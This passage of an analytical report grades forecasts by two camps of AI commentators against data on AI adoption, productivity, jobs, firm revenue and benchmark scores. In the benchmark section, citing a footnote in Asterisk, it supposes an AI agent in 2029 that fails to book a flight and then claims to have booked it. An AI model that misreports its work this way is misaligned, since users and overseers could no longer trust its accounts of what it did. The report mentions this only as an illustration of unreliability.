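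| Failed | The date has passed without the predicted result, or a clear counterexample has appeared | His forecast that American liberals and conservatives would use separate internet services by 2026 |
| Mixed | Part of the claim came true and part did not, or two reasonable measures disagree | The time-horizon forecast in *AI 2027*, which was on pace by one version of the graph and a third too fast by the other |
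| Not yet testable | The claim is clear, but its date or the condition it depends on has not arrived | Acemoglu's total productivity gain by about 2034 |
| Too vague to grade | Fair graders with the same facts could reach opposite verdicts | Marcus's forecast of "modest lasting" adoption by companies in 2024 |

A claim with no end date, such as one that something will "always" be slow, can be graded no higher than "held so far." A grade of "held" also means little when the other camp would have predicted the same thing, so each verdict needs a note on whether the two camps disagreed about the claim when it was made.

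## Adoption by people and firms

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought it "not even clear if the speed of diffusion is greater today" than in the past. In the same passage, which *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes, they suggested that people may have adopted generative AI much more slowly than the personal computer (PC), depending on the measure. By September they were more certain, writing "We completely disagree" about AI boosters' belief that adoption is unprecedentedly fast. That summer the AI Futures Project had written that AI "appears to be the fastest-spreading technology ever", and that the time people spend using it would "go up quickly". Unlike most disagreements between the two camps, this one can be checked against data.

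### What American adults report

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, describe the survey behind the 40% figure that both camps quote. They question Americans aged 18 to 64 online, about 5,000 per round in 2024. They define generative AI, give examples such as ChatGPT, and ask whether respondents have heard of it. Those who have not, a quarter of the 2024 sample, skip the remaining questions. They then ask the other respondents who are employed, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", which follows the wording of a government survey about computers that began in 1984.

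The respondents belong to a commercial panel, so they may be more comfortable with technology than other people. The economists weighted the answers to match official labour statistics and compared the results with two other surveys. In another online panel, 40.7% reported any use, compared with 39.6% in their own survey. The Pew Research Center, which samples postal addresses and includes people without internet access, found that 27% of working-age adults had tried ChatGPT by February 2024, compared with 29% in the economists' survey later that year.

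They now publish quarterly results through FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in series such as *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*. The weekly and hourly figures below come from The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

| Measure | Second half of 2024 | April to June 2026 |
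|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Employed adults who use it for their job | 33.3% | 45.2% |
| Employed adults who used it for work last week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours in which it assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |

Overall use rose every quarter. Use for work dipped to 31.0% at the end of 2024 and has risen in each of the six quarters since.

The figure for hours is the least certain. People report how many days they used AI and choose a time band for how long they used it on those days. As Bick, Blandin and Deming explain in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted*, the bands give a lower and an upper bound, and the published number is the midpoint. Somebody who worked 40 hours and used AI on three days, for 15 to 59 minutes each day, could have used it for 1.9% to 7.4% of the week and would be counted as 4.6%.

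The FRED Blog interprets the rising lines as more people using AI and existing users relying on it more heavily. By a rough calculation, new users account for about three quarters of the rise in assisted hours. Dividing assisted hours by the share of weekly users gives about 14.5% of a user's working time in late 2024 and 16% in spring 2026, or a little under and a little over six hours of a 40-hour week.

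Narayanan and Kapoor's figure of 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours came from the August 2024 survey alone. When the economists added the November survey, the range became 1% to 5%. The version published in a journal in 2026, also called *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, gives 1% to 7%, still for late 2024, and raises the estimated share of adults using AI from nearly 40% to 45%. The slow-diffusion camp's best number was therefore probably too low when they used it, though even at the top of the newest range, more than nine in ten work hours did not involve AI.

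Other surveys also find that AI use is widespread but limited. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) links AI use to detailed job tasks. In 80% of occupations and on 40% of tasks, at least one worker in five uses AI. That share reaches half in only 40% of occupations and on fewer than 3% of tasks, according to the St. Louis Fed's 2026 summary of the research, published with the same title. Estimates of which tasks AI could do, the kind Acemoglu started from, explain only about half of the differences in AI use between workers. Some people use AI for more of their tasks than colleagues who do similar work.

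Only a minority of people use AI daily. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, updated on 18 November 2026, nearly 90% of users report weekly use, but only about a quarter report daily use. Gallup found that 12% of employees used AI daily in their role in November 2025, according to *AI Adoption tells Two Separate Stories*. By August 2026, 16% used it daily and 32% used it at least a few times a week. Daily use among employees therefore grew quickly, by a third in nine months, but from a low base.

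### The PC and the internet at the same age

Bick and colleagues copied the old survey question about PCs, so they can compare the adoption of AI and the PC a similar number of years after each was introduced. They date the PC from IBM's 1981 model, the internet from its opening to commercial traffic in 1995, and generative AI from ChatGPT's release in 2022.

| Measure | Generative AI | PC | Internet |
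|---|---|---|---|
| Any use | 39% after two years | 20% after three years | 20% after two years |
| Use for work | 27% after two years | 25% after three years | No separate figure |
| Use outside work | 34% after two years | 5% after three years | No separate figure |
| Time to reach about 40% of adults | Two years | About 12 years | About five years |
| Share of work hours | 1% to 5% after two years | No figure | No figure |

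The times in the fourth row come from the St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, and the last row uses the economists' estimate from before the journal revision.

AI has gained users faster than the PC and the internet did, and most of its lead over the PC came from use outside work. The 2024 version of the paper describes work adoption as about equal to the PC's, while the 2026 version describes it as faster. The latest figure for work adoption is 45%, three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, far above the PC's 25% at three years.

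The starting dates are debatable. Three popular home computers went on sale in 1977, and counting from then would make PC adoption look even slower. Bick and colleagues disclose that they chose their dates partly by asking ChatGPT. The 1984 question also asked about "a computer", so it must have counted people who worked on older and larger machines, which overstates PC adoption.

The economists grant Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about the PC's higher cost, and accept that equal numbers of users need not mean equal benefits.

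The objection about hours is harder to settle because the questions about intensity were new in 2024 and there is no comparable data from 1984. If a quarter of workers used computers in 1984, and AI assisted 4.1% of all work hours in late 2024, the PC accounted for a larger share of work hours if its users spent more than about 16% of their time on it, or six and a half hours of a 40-hour week. They very likely did, since many of them were secretaries and other office staff. Measured by hours, the order therefore probably reverses, with the PC ahead of AI two or three years after introduction.

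The same calculation for spring 2026 is less favorable to the slow-diffusion view. To match AI's 6.3% share of work hours, computer users in 1984 would have had to average about ten hours a week, which is plausible for typists but doubtful for managers. Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that AI was spreading more slowly than the PC was reasonable in April 2025, but by mid-2026 it depended on a guess about how much office workers used computers forty years earlier. There is too little data to make a similar guess for the internet.

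Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* covers a longer period, charting the share of American households using each technology from electricity to the internet. Newer technologies generally spread faster than older ones. This supports Epoch AI's conclusion that AI is being adopted faster than most technologies in history, but it also makes AI's speed less surprising.

### Work that takes nobody's hours

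An hour at a keyboard in 1984 also differs from an hour with AI in 2026, because a person can hand AI a task in one minute and collect the result later. The survey counts that minute but not the time the AI spends on the task.

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, classified a million conversations from Claude's consumer app. Between late 2024 and August 2025, the share in which users handed over a whole task with little back-and-forth rose from 27% to 39%. The classification used a newer model than in earlier rounds, and when the researchers repeated it with the old model, the rise was smaller but still significant. Among businesses that connect their own software to Claude, 77% of use was automation of this kind.

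The trend was less steady afterwards. In its January 2026 edition, Anthropic put automated use of the app at 45% of conversations, down from 49% in August, and collaborative use at 52%. New users and new features change these shares, so a rise or fall over a few months is weak evidence of how much people trust AI.

Appel and colleagues call AI's adoption speed "unprecedented". They again support this with a count of users, a Gallup finding that 40% of American employees used AI at work, up from 20% two years earlier, and with the comparison by Bick and colleagues. Their own data can't show how many people use AI, because they sample only conversations with Claude, but they do show that its use is concentrated in some countries. Singapore uses Claude 4.6 times as much as its working-age population would predict, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. They also found that some firms may have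 to modernise their data before AI can do complex work for them, which is one of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

### ChatGPT's users and the reasoning models

ChatGPT's user numbers have not followed the pattern Narayanan and Kapoor described. They had argued that growth slowed sharply once curious early users ran out, at 100 million and then 200 million. But OpenAI reported more than 300 million weekly users in December 2024, and Altman gave a figure of 800 million in October 2025. Their warning about early growth still has some merit. They note that the game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads started at least as fast as ChatGPT, and that Threads turned out to be something of a dud, though ChatGPT did not. One message a week is enough to count as a weekly user, so the total doesn't measure how much people use ChatGPT.

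As evidence on depth of use, they relied on the finding that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used "thinking" models on any given day. In an interview with O'Reilly, Narayanan gave Altman's fuller figures, which were under 1% of free users and under 7% of paying users. Most users don't pay, so the overall figure was probably still near 1%, but paying users, who had the most reason to want the better models, were several times as likely to use them.

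Days after GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Altman said the share of users who used reasoning models each day had risen from under 1% to 7% on the free plan and from 7% to 24% on the basic paid plan. Narayanan had used the earlier figures to illustrate how people adopt AI slowly because they must learn new skills and change their habits. Users had little time to learn new skills in those few days, so the rise counts against that explanation.

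In December 2025 Wired reported that OpenAI had stopped automatically sending free users' harder questions to a reasoning model, so those users had to select it themselves again. The 1% figure was already out of date when Narayanan and Kapoor published it in September 2025, though they noted that GPT-5 had raised use. Altman's newer shares are too old to describe 2026. These figures are better evidence about OpenAI's product decisions than about how long diffusion takes.

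### Counting firms

Surveys of firms give lower numbers. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked about using AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about "any of its business functions", which adds marketing, accounting and other office work, so results from before and after the change are not directly comparable.

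Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, that about 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, based on a newly worded question. Under the old wording, adoption had grown by 68% in the year to September 2025, to roughly 10% of firms. Joining the two series makes adoption appear to nearly double that autumn, but most of the increase comes from the new wording. Under the new wording, adoption rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (August 2026).

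Whether adoption by firms is speeding up depends on whether growth is measured in percentage points or proportionally. Adoption rose four points in eight months, faster than the rise of about four points in a year recorded with the old question, but the proportional growth rate was about half the earlier one. Neither comparison is quite fair because the question changed.

Allen also compares the Census rate with two other measures for late 2025. About 41% of workers in the survey by Bick and colleagues used generative AI for work, and a survey of senior managers implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. According to TechInformed, the Fed's explanations for the differences include who answers, how the question is framed, how much use counts as adoption, and the wish to look modern.

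All three figures can be true at once. In a group of ten firms, one might have 910 employees and the others ten each. If only the large firm uses AI, and 40% of its staff use it, then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 91% of workers are at a firm that has, and 36% of workers use it. The Census rate counts a corner shop and a bank as one firm each. Managers may also not know whether their staff use AI. Bick and colleagues cite the head of the cloud storage company Box, who recalled employees signing up on their own for a year or two before their IT departments were involved.

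AI use has risen similarly among European firms. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, surveys firms with ten or more employees and asks whether they use any of a list of AI technologies. The share that do was 8% in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Leaving out the smallest firms raises the share, so these figures don't mean that European firms were ahead of American ones.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports on a survey of senior executives in seven countries, conducted between May and July 2026. In most of the countries, executives forecast that fewer firms would be using generative AI in three years, with the largest falls in the United States, Britain and Germany. They expected other kinds of AI to spread, and on balance 4% of firms expected to go from using no AI to using some. It is unclear how well executives can forecast this, and a firm might drop a separate chatbot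 because its ordinary software now includes one. Still, few of them seem to expect rapid adoption.

### Agents, profits and the 95% figure

A firm can count as using AI even if it uses very little. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) comes closer to measuring how extensively firms use it. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40% said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, though "scaling" can mean expansion within a single department. The share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was unchanged at 37%.

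This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, with firms taking up a new capability quickly and reorganising around it slowly. But it is not strong evidence for their view, because the answers are managers' own estimates, "any effect" doesn't show whether the effect is growing, and a firm that began scaling agents in spring 2026 has had little time to profit from them. AI's effect on output also can't be determined from a survey of managers.

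Sceptics more often quote a worse number, that 95% of companies' AI pilots fail. News stories took it from *The GenAI Divide*, published in July 2025 by MIT NANDA, a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that works on networks of AI agents. The report drew on a review of about 300 publicly announced projects, interviews with people at 52 organisations and answers from 153 senior managers at four industry conferences. None of these is a random sample of firms. A tool counted as a success only if its users or executives thought it had a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit.

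NANDA's 95% is the share of organisations that had not put a task-specific AI tool into successful use, not the share of pilots that failed. 60% of organisations had evaluated such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use. So a quarter of the organisations that ran a pilot succeeded, and the 95% includes the 40% that never evaluated a tool. For general chatbots, 50% had run a pilot and 40% had gone on to use them, or four in five of those that ran a pilot. NANDA's team also recommended AI systems that learn and remember, the kind of technology that the project promotes. The slow camp has better evidence and would do well not to cite this figure.

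### What customers pay

The AI Futures Project suggested that the simplest measure of how much AI matters to people might be what they will pay for it. By that measure, growth is much steeper than in any survey, though none of the 2026 figures is audited and most come from unnamed sources.

OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025, according to its finance chief (Sherwood News, *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says*, 2026). In August 2026 The Business Times reported a run rate above $40 billion. On 29 September Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put annual recurring revenue near $70 billion. A rise of three quarters in under seven weeks suggests that the two outlets used different measures, and the Axios figure needs confirmation. Reuters, citing one source, reported that Anthropic's run rate was above $65 billion at the end of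 July.

Based on the lower OpenAI figure, the two companies' combined revenue was more than $105 billion by August 2026. The leading companies' combined revenue had been $30.5 billion in December 2025, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was $110 billion. Revenue more than tripled in about eight months, while the share of American work hours with AI assistance took well over a year to grow by half.

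The revenue figure is worldwide, while the hours figure covers only the United States. A run rate also multiplies a recent month's revenue by twelve, which assumes that revenue will hold steady. Some customers are AI start-ups spending their investors' money. Even so, a gap this wide is hard to explain unless a fairly small group of customers is paying for much heavier use, probably including software that calls AI models automatically. That fits the fast camp's argument that the boldest adopters matter more than the average one. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that $105 billion is roughly 0.1 percent of world output.

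### Grading the two claims

The slow camp's claim that AI is not spreading unusually fast once intensity of use is counted gets a grade of **mixed**. The camp was right that use is shallow, with 6.3% of work hours assisted and about a quarter of users active every day. Its comparison with the PC has held up less well. AI is clearly ahead of the PC by number of users, including at work. By hours of use, AI was probably behind in 2024, but it is uncertain whether it still is in 2026. The camps disagreed about this when they wrote, so the result is evidence between them, but it is weak evidence because the slow forecast allows for very wide use.

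The fast camp's claim, "All of these numbers are the lowest they will ever be", has **held so far**. One of the figures it referred to, from the Stack Overflow survey of programmers that the AI Futures Project cited, can be compared directly with a later one: 76% were using AI tools or planned to, and the 2025 edition found 84%. None of the quarterly measures by Bick and colleagues has fallen since the claim appeared. However, Stanford Digital Economy Lab notes that a survey by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues found use at work falling, while Gallup and Bick and colleagues found it rising. The executives also forecast a decline in generative AI use. Both camps expected use to rise, so the grade favours neither.

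The AI Futures Project predicted that time spent with AI would "go up quickly" but gave no rate, so the prediction is **too vague to grade**. Work hours assisted by AI have been growing by roughly 30% a year. If that continued, AI would assist a quarter of American work hours in late 2031, a pace that one camp could call quick and the other normal.

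## Productivity, output and employment

An hour of work with AI matters to the economy only if people get more done in it. In his slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan turns the share of work hours that involve AI into an estimate of that gain. He pairs his range of 0.5% to 3.5% of hours with a rise in labour productivity, or output per hour worked, of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. The second range is a quarter of the first, so the estimate assumes that people produce 25% more in an hour with AI than in an hour without it:

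gain in labour productivity = share of work hours with AI × extra output in those hours

The result is the total amount by which AI has raised output per hour so far, not a yearly growth rate. The survey figures Bick and colleagues have published since then increase the total.

| Extra output in an hour with AI | Second half of 2024 (4.1% of hours) | April to June 2026 (6.3% of hours) |
|---|---|---|
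| 10% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| 25% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 40% | 1.6% | 2.5% |

At 25%, the total rose by a little over half a point in about twenty months, or roughly a third of a point a year. By comparison, output per hour in American nonfarm businesses grew 1.5% a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). An extra third of a point a year would be welcome but would not transform the economy.

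Acemoglu expected AI to save money within ten years on tasks that make up 4.6% of the economy, but in the newer data AI already assists 6.3% of work hours. If AI brings a 27% labour saving in those hours and labour is 53.5% of costs, as he assumed, it has already raised total factor productivity by about 0.9%, compared with the 0.66% he forecast for the full ten years. Counting only the growth in AI-assisted hours since late 2024 gives a rise of 0.3%, about half of his ten-year total in under two years.

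The comparison is loose because the hours are self-reported estimates, and asking a chatbot one question during an hour's work does not automate that work. Acemoglu's total remains above these figures only if the average saving is less than about 20%.

### Programmers with and without AI

Researchers have studied programmers more closely than any other AI users. For its first trial, in early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 real tasks on projects they had worked on for about five years on average. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

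The slowdown probably does not apply to most programming. These developers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and they used tools from early 2025. Their mistaken belief about how AI affected their speed is more worrying, because most other evidence on time saved, including surveys of workers and executives, also depends on people's impressions.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and reported the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an uncertainty range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out zero effect.

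METR did not trust these numbers, because a randomised trial needs people to do some work without AI and many no longer wanted to. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason. Those were probably the tasks where AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off some developers. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than the measured one, and set out to redesign the study.

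People who turn down paid work because they would have to do it without a tool must value the tool. But they may value it because it makes the work less tedious, which would not show up in output.

Field studies count what developers produce in their ordinary work, without requiring anyone to give up AI. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues found pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) at 2.09 times the baseline. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026 in *AI boosts worker productivity*. Downloads did not rise to match. The effect is smaller for measures closer to what a customer would notice.

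The formula behind Narayanan's July keynote predicts a gap of about this size. He estimated that writing and debugging code make up perhaps a third of a software engineer's job. If AI makes that part 2.8 times as fast, the whole job becomes about 1.27 times as fast (1/(0.667 + 0.333/2.8)), which is close to the 30% rise in releases.

Some of the match may be coincidence. The 180% is the top of a range, and activity is not the same as speed, since developers who can produce code easily may write more of it than a release needs. In later years, the same comparison could test Narayanan's "third". If releases start to catch up with code, AI is taking over the deciding and delivering as well, and the figure is out of date.

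### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of almost 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70% of the firms used AI, yet more than 80% reported that it had affected neither employment nor productivity in the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

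They expected much larger effects over the next three years, forecasting on average that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. The productivity gain is nearly half a point a year, somewhat faster than the third of a point implied by hours of use. In a separate survey, employees expected AI to raise employment by 0.5%.

Executives who have seen no effect from AI but expect one soon may run firms in the early part of the productivity J-curve, before the gains arrive. They may also be repeating what they read about AI, and a survey cannot show which explanation is right. Either way, their forecast is several times Acemoglu's. Multiplying their 1.4% by his labour share gives a gain of about 0.75% in total factor productivity, more than he forecasts for ten years, in less than a third of the time.

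### Productivity across the economy

Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses grew 2.0% in 2023, 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to figures the Bureau of Labor Statistics published on 5 November 2026. It grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, but growth over the previous twelve months slowed from 2.8% in the first quarter to 2.3% in the second and 2.1% in the third.

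Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown 2.2% a year, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle. Productivity growth has so far returned to its average rate since 1947, which is also 2.2%.

The slowdown from 2024 to 2025 is also relevant to what Altman and others in the industry expected of agents in 2025. According to Newport, Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, claimed early that year that agents would soon unleash a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. The national figures show no such revolution, although a change at a few companies would be too small to appear in them.

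Total factor productivity is a better indicator of AI's effects than output per hour, which also rises when firms buy more equipment for each worker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), released in March, reports total factor productivity growth of 0.8% in 2025, after 1.5% in 2024. At that time, the bureau estimated that output per hour grew 2.2% in 2025, with 0.9 points coming from more capital per worker and 0.4 from a more skilled or experienced workforce.

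The San Francisco Fed's quarterly *Total Factor Productivity* series rose 1.1% in the year to mid-2026. Adjusted for utilisation, meaning how hard firms are working their staff and machines, it fell 0.42%, with most of the fall in the first half of 2026. These figures date from 10 August. A September revision to the national accounts raised second-quarter business productivity growth from 1.2% to 2.0%, so the fall may turn out to be smaller.

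### Why nobody can yet credit AI

A rise in productivity that coincides with the spread of AI may have other causes. *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) compares recent growth in American business with two earlier periods.

| Period | Output per hour, growth a year | Total factor productivity, growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 to 2004, the computer and internet boom | 3.3% | 2.0% |
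| 2005 to 2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Early 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Growth in output per hour rose by one percentage point after 2022, but total factor productivity accounts for only 0.2 points of that. Investment and heavier utilisation together contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly double their earlier contribution. Gains from utilisation are the most likely to fade, since firms can't keep running people and machines harder indefinitely.

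Investment is harder to interpret, because a lot of it is spending on AI. Growth accounting assigns new equipment a contribution based on its cost, whether or not the equipment is useful. If a firm's new servers were useless, the statistics would show a contribution from capital and an offsetting reduction in total factor productivity. The statistics would look the same today if the servers were going to become useful in three years. During an investment boom, neither weak total factor productivity nor strong output per hour is therefore good evidence of whether AI is raising productivity.

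AI has spread unevenly across industries, so comparing them should help show its effect on productivity. Li finds that industries adopting AI faster do not contribute more to productivity growth than they did before the pandemic. Adoption is highest in professional services, information, finance and education, but of these only professional services increased its contribution. The summaries in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity* pages also show no clear pattern for 2025. Output per hour rose in 35 of 46 trade industries but in only 15 of 30 selected service industries. In wholesale trade overall, it rose 4.4%.

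Software is the most promising exception. According to the Tribune's *Software and Gambling leads US productivity gains*, a report on the bureau's data, output per hour at software publishers rose 12.9% in 2025, after 4.0% in 2024, with more output from fewer hours. This is at most suggestive evidence of an effect from coding agents, because software publishers have averaged gains of 9.7% a year over a longer period, and long-distance railways gained 11.3%.

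The figures also change after publication. In January 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that nonfarm productivity grew at an annualised 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025. It later raised this to 5.2%, because it had revised hours worked downwards while output stayed the same. The estimate in the November release is 4.5%. In that release the bureau also raised the annual figures for 2024 and 2025 by 0.2 points each, and it had scheduled another revision of the latest quarter for 8 December.

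### Brynjolfsson's reading and the 1990s

Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who helped develop the idea of the J-curve, argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that firms were moving from investing in AI to benefiting from it. The government had just revised its count of American jobs down by about 403,000, but output remained strong, so he reasoned that each worker must have been producing more. He estimated that productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade.

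Later data have weakened his case, which relied partly on an estimate that GDP grew 3.7% in the last quarter of 2025. The bureau now estimates that nonfarm business output, a narrower measure than GDP, grew 1.0% that quarter, and that productivity grew 2.3% over the whole year. That is still faster than in the 2010s, but it no longer looks like a sudden break, particularly since productivity grew faster in 2024, when agents were much less capable.

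The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) estimates the chance that the economy is now in a long period of fast productivity growth. It uses a statistical model that treats the economy as switching between long periods of fast and slow growth. With data to the end of 2025, the estimate is 57% using output per hour and 21% using total factor productivity.

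The economists also ran the model using only data up to 1997. Output per hour was then giving a stronger signal than total factor productivity, much as it is today. The model did not detect the boom that is now generally recognised. They take this as a reason for cautious optimism. It is also a reason to distrust any confident verdict on AI from the 2026 figures, favourable or not, since many periods that looked a little like 1996 did not turn into booms.

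### Jobs, and the young workers who did not get them

The overall job market shows no sign of mass replacement of workers by AI. American unemployment was 4.1% in July 2026 and, as Li notes, had stayed close to that level since late 2024. Hiring was weak, with an average gain of 44,300 jobs a month in the six months to July. Unemployment stayed steady because growth in the supply of workers slowed along with demand. Workers' share of output was 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, but this figure does not show that AI was the cause.

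In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) surveyed about 25,000 workers in Denmark in 11 occupations that AI might affect, such as accounting, teaching and software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that AI had made no detectable difference to either by the end of 2024, and they ruled out average effects larger than about 1%. Workers who used AI reported saving roughly 3% of their work time.

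That 3% roughly agrees with the conversion from hours to output. American weekly users spend about 16% of their working time with AI, and a quarter of that is 4%. A saving this small may also explain why pay didn't change, since a worker who saves an hour a week isn't much more valuable to an employer and may use the hour for something else.

The best evidence of harm concerns early-career workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records from ADP, which processes wages for millions of Americans. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022, while employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. An August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, put the gap at 19%.

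The Danish and American results may both be right. A firm that stops hiring beginners leaves the pay and hours of its existing staff unchanged, so a survey of people who already have jobs could easily miss the drop in hiring. The Danish data also end before coding agents became useful.

Remote work is a rival explanation. Most of the jobs that are highly exposed to AI can be done from home, and employers may not want to train beginners they rarely see. Young people would then lose out in the same jobs where AI is strongest. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that the gap remained when they left out jobs suited to remote work. The timing does less to separate the two explanations. Remote work spread in 2020, well before the gap opened, but the hiring boom of 2021 and 2022 could have hidden its effect until firms cut back, which was also when ChatGPT appeared.

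Neither explanation easily accounts for the gap growing between 2025 and 2026, unless firms are still adjusting to remote work after six years. AI improved quickly in that period, which slightly favours the AI explanation.

### Why AI has not replaced software engineers

The two camps' forecasts about jobs should diverge first in software engineering. In June 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor published an essay called *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, subtitled *Coding agents as normal technology*. AI has not replaced the profession as a whole, although Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had dropped by nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak by July 2025. The prediction that it won't has no date, so a single year's results can't settle it.

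Their view of jobs does not depend on AI being bad at the work. Narayanan's slides give the example of radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, said people should stop training radiologists because AI would be better than them within five years. That period ended in 2021, and official projections still show the profession growing for decades. Narayanan adds that this does not seem to be because radiologists beat AI at any particular task. He suggests that a job may be more than the bundle of tasks economists divide it into.

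The radiology example shows software engineers how a profession can survive tools that do most of its visible work. But if nobody can identify what keeps radiologists employed, there is no way to tell how long it will last, or whether it protects a 23-year-old programmer whose job consisted mostly of tasks that agents now do. The gap Demirer, Musolff and Yang found between code and releases supports the essay's forecast better than the radiology example does, because it shows where the remaining work is.

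### Grading the economic forecasts

Acemoglu's forecast that AI will raise total factor productivity by 0.66% by about 2034 cannot be tested yet, and national statistics may never be precise enough to test it. The gain amounts to 0.064 points a year, while an ordinary revision moved annual growth in output per hour by 0.2 points. The only way to check the forecast is to multiply the hours people spend with AI by the time it saves them. By that method the forecast looks too low, and by 2034 it will probably look far too low, unless AI saves much less time in everyday work than in the experiments he used, which METR's first trial suggests is possible.

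Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that transformative economic effects will take decades has held so far. A jump in unemployment or a productivity boom would have contradicted it, and neither has happened. This is only weak evidence for their view over faster forecasts, since Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario also had AI adding nothing to GDP by 2026, and *AI 2027* puts its sharp break in 2027. The employment gap for young workers comes closest to a counterexample. But Narayanan already allows for the ruin of some professions and hasn't said how many or how quickly, so the gap wouldn't refute him even if AI caused all of it.

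The prediction that 2027 will be "pretty much like the world in 2025" is **not yet testable**. Late 2026 closely resembles 2025 on the economic measures, with productivity growing at about the same rate and unemployment hardly changed by July. Developments inside the AI companies are the most likely to prove the prediction wrong.

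## Benchmark scores and the reliability of agents

Agents may have changed the economy so little because firms are slow to use them, or because they are less reliable than their benchmark scores suggest. In *New Paper* (February 2026), Stephan Rabanser and his Princeton colleagues Kapoor and Narayanan suggest unreliability as one reason why agents' economic effects have been gradual despite their high scores.

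In their joint essay, the two camps thought AI might saturate the benchmarks in three 2025 model reports by 2027 or 2028 and still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. According to a footnote in Asterisk, a human travel agent might choose an inconvenient flight but would not send a customer to London instead of Paris, whereas an AI in 2029 might get lost in the airline's website, fail to book anything and then claim to have booked the flight.

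### How far the benchmarks have saturated

The signatories call a benchmark saturated when AI does at least as well as expert humans on all its tasks, with both graded by the benchmark's own rules. They thought one system might do this without being tuned separately for each test. Their list includes question-and-answer tests such as Humanity's Last Exam and tests of agents such as SWE-bench, and they thought even the third version of ARC-AGI might become saturated.

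Scores have risen fastest on ARC-AGI. Its first version consists of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, has verified scores on it of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The third version uses interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best AI score was about 0.5% when it came out in March 2026, and Opus 5 reached 30% in July.

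*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September, reports two scores for the model. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working context. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure to compare with other models. By that figure the test is not saturated, and the 99.9% counts only if the second harness isn't a form of tuning.

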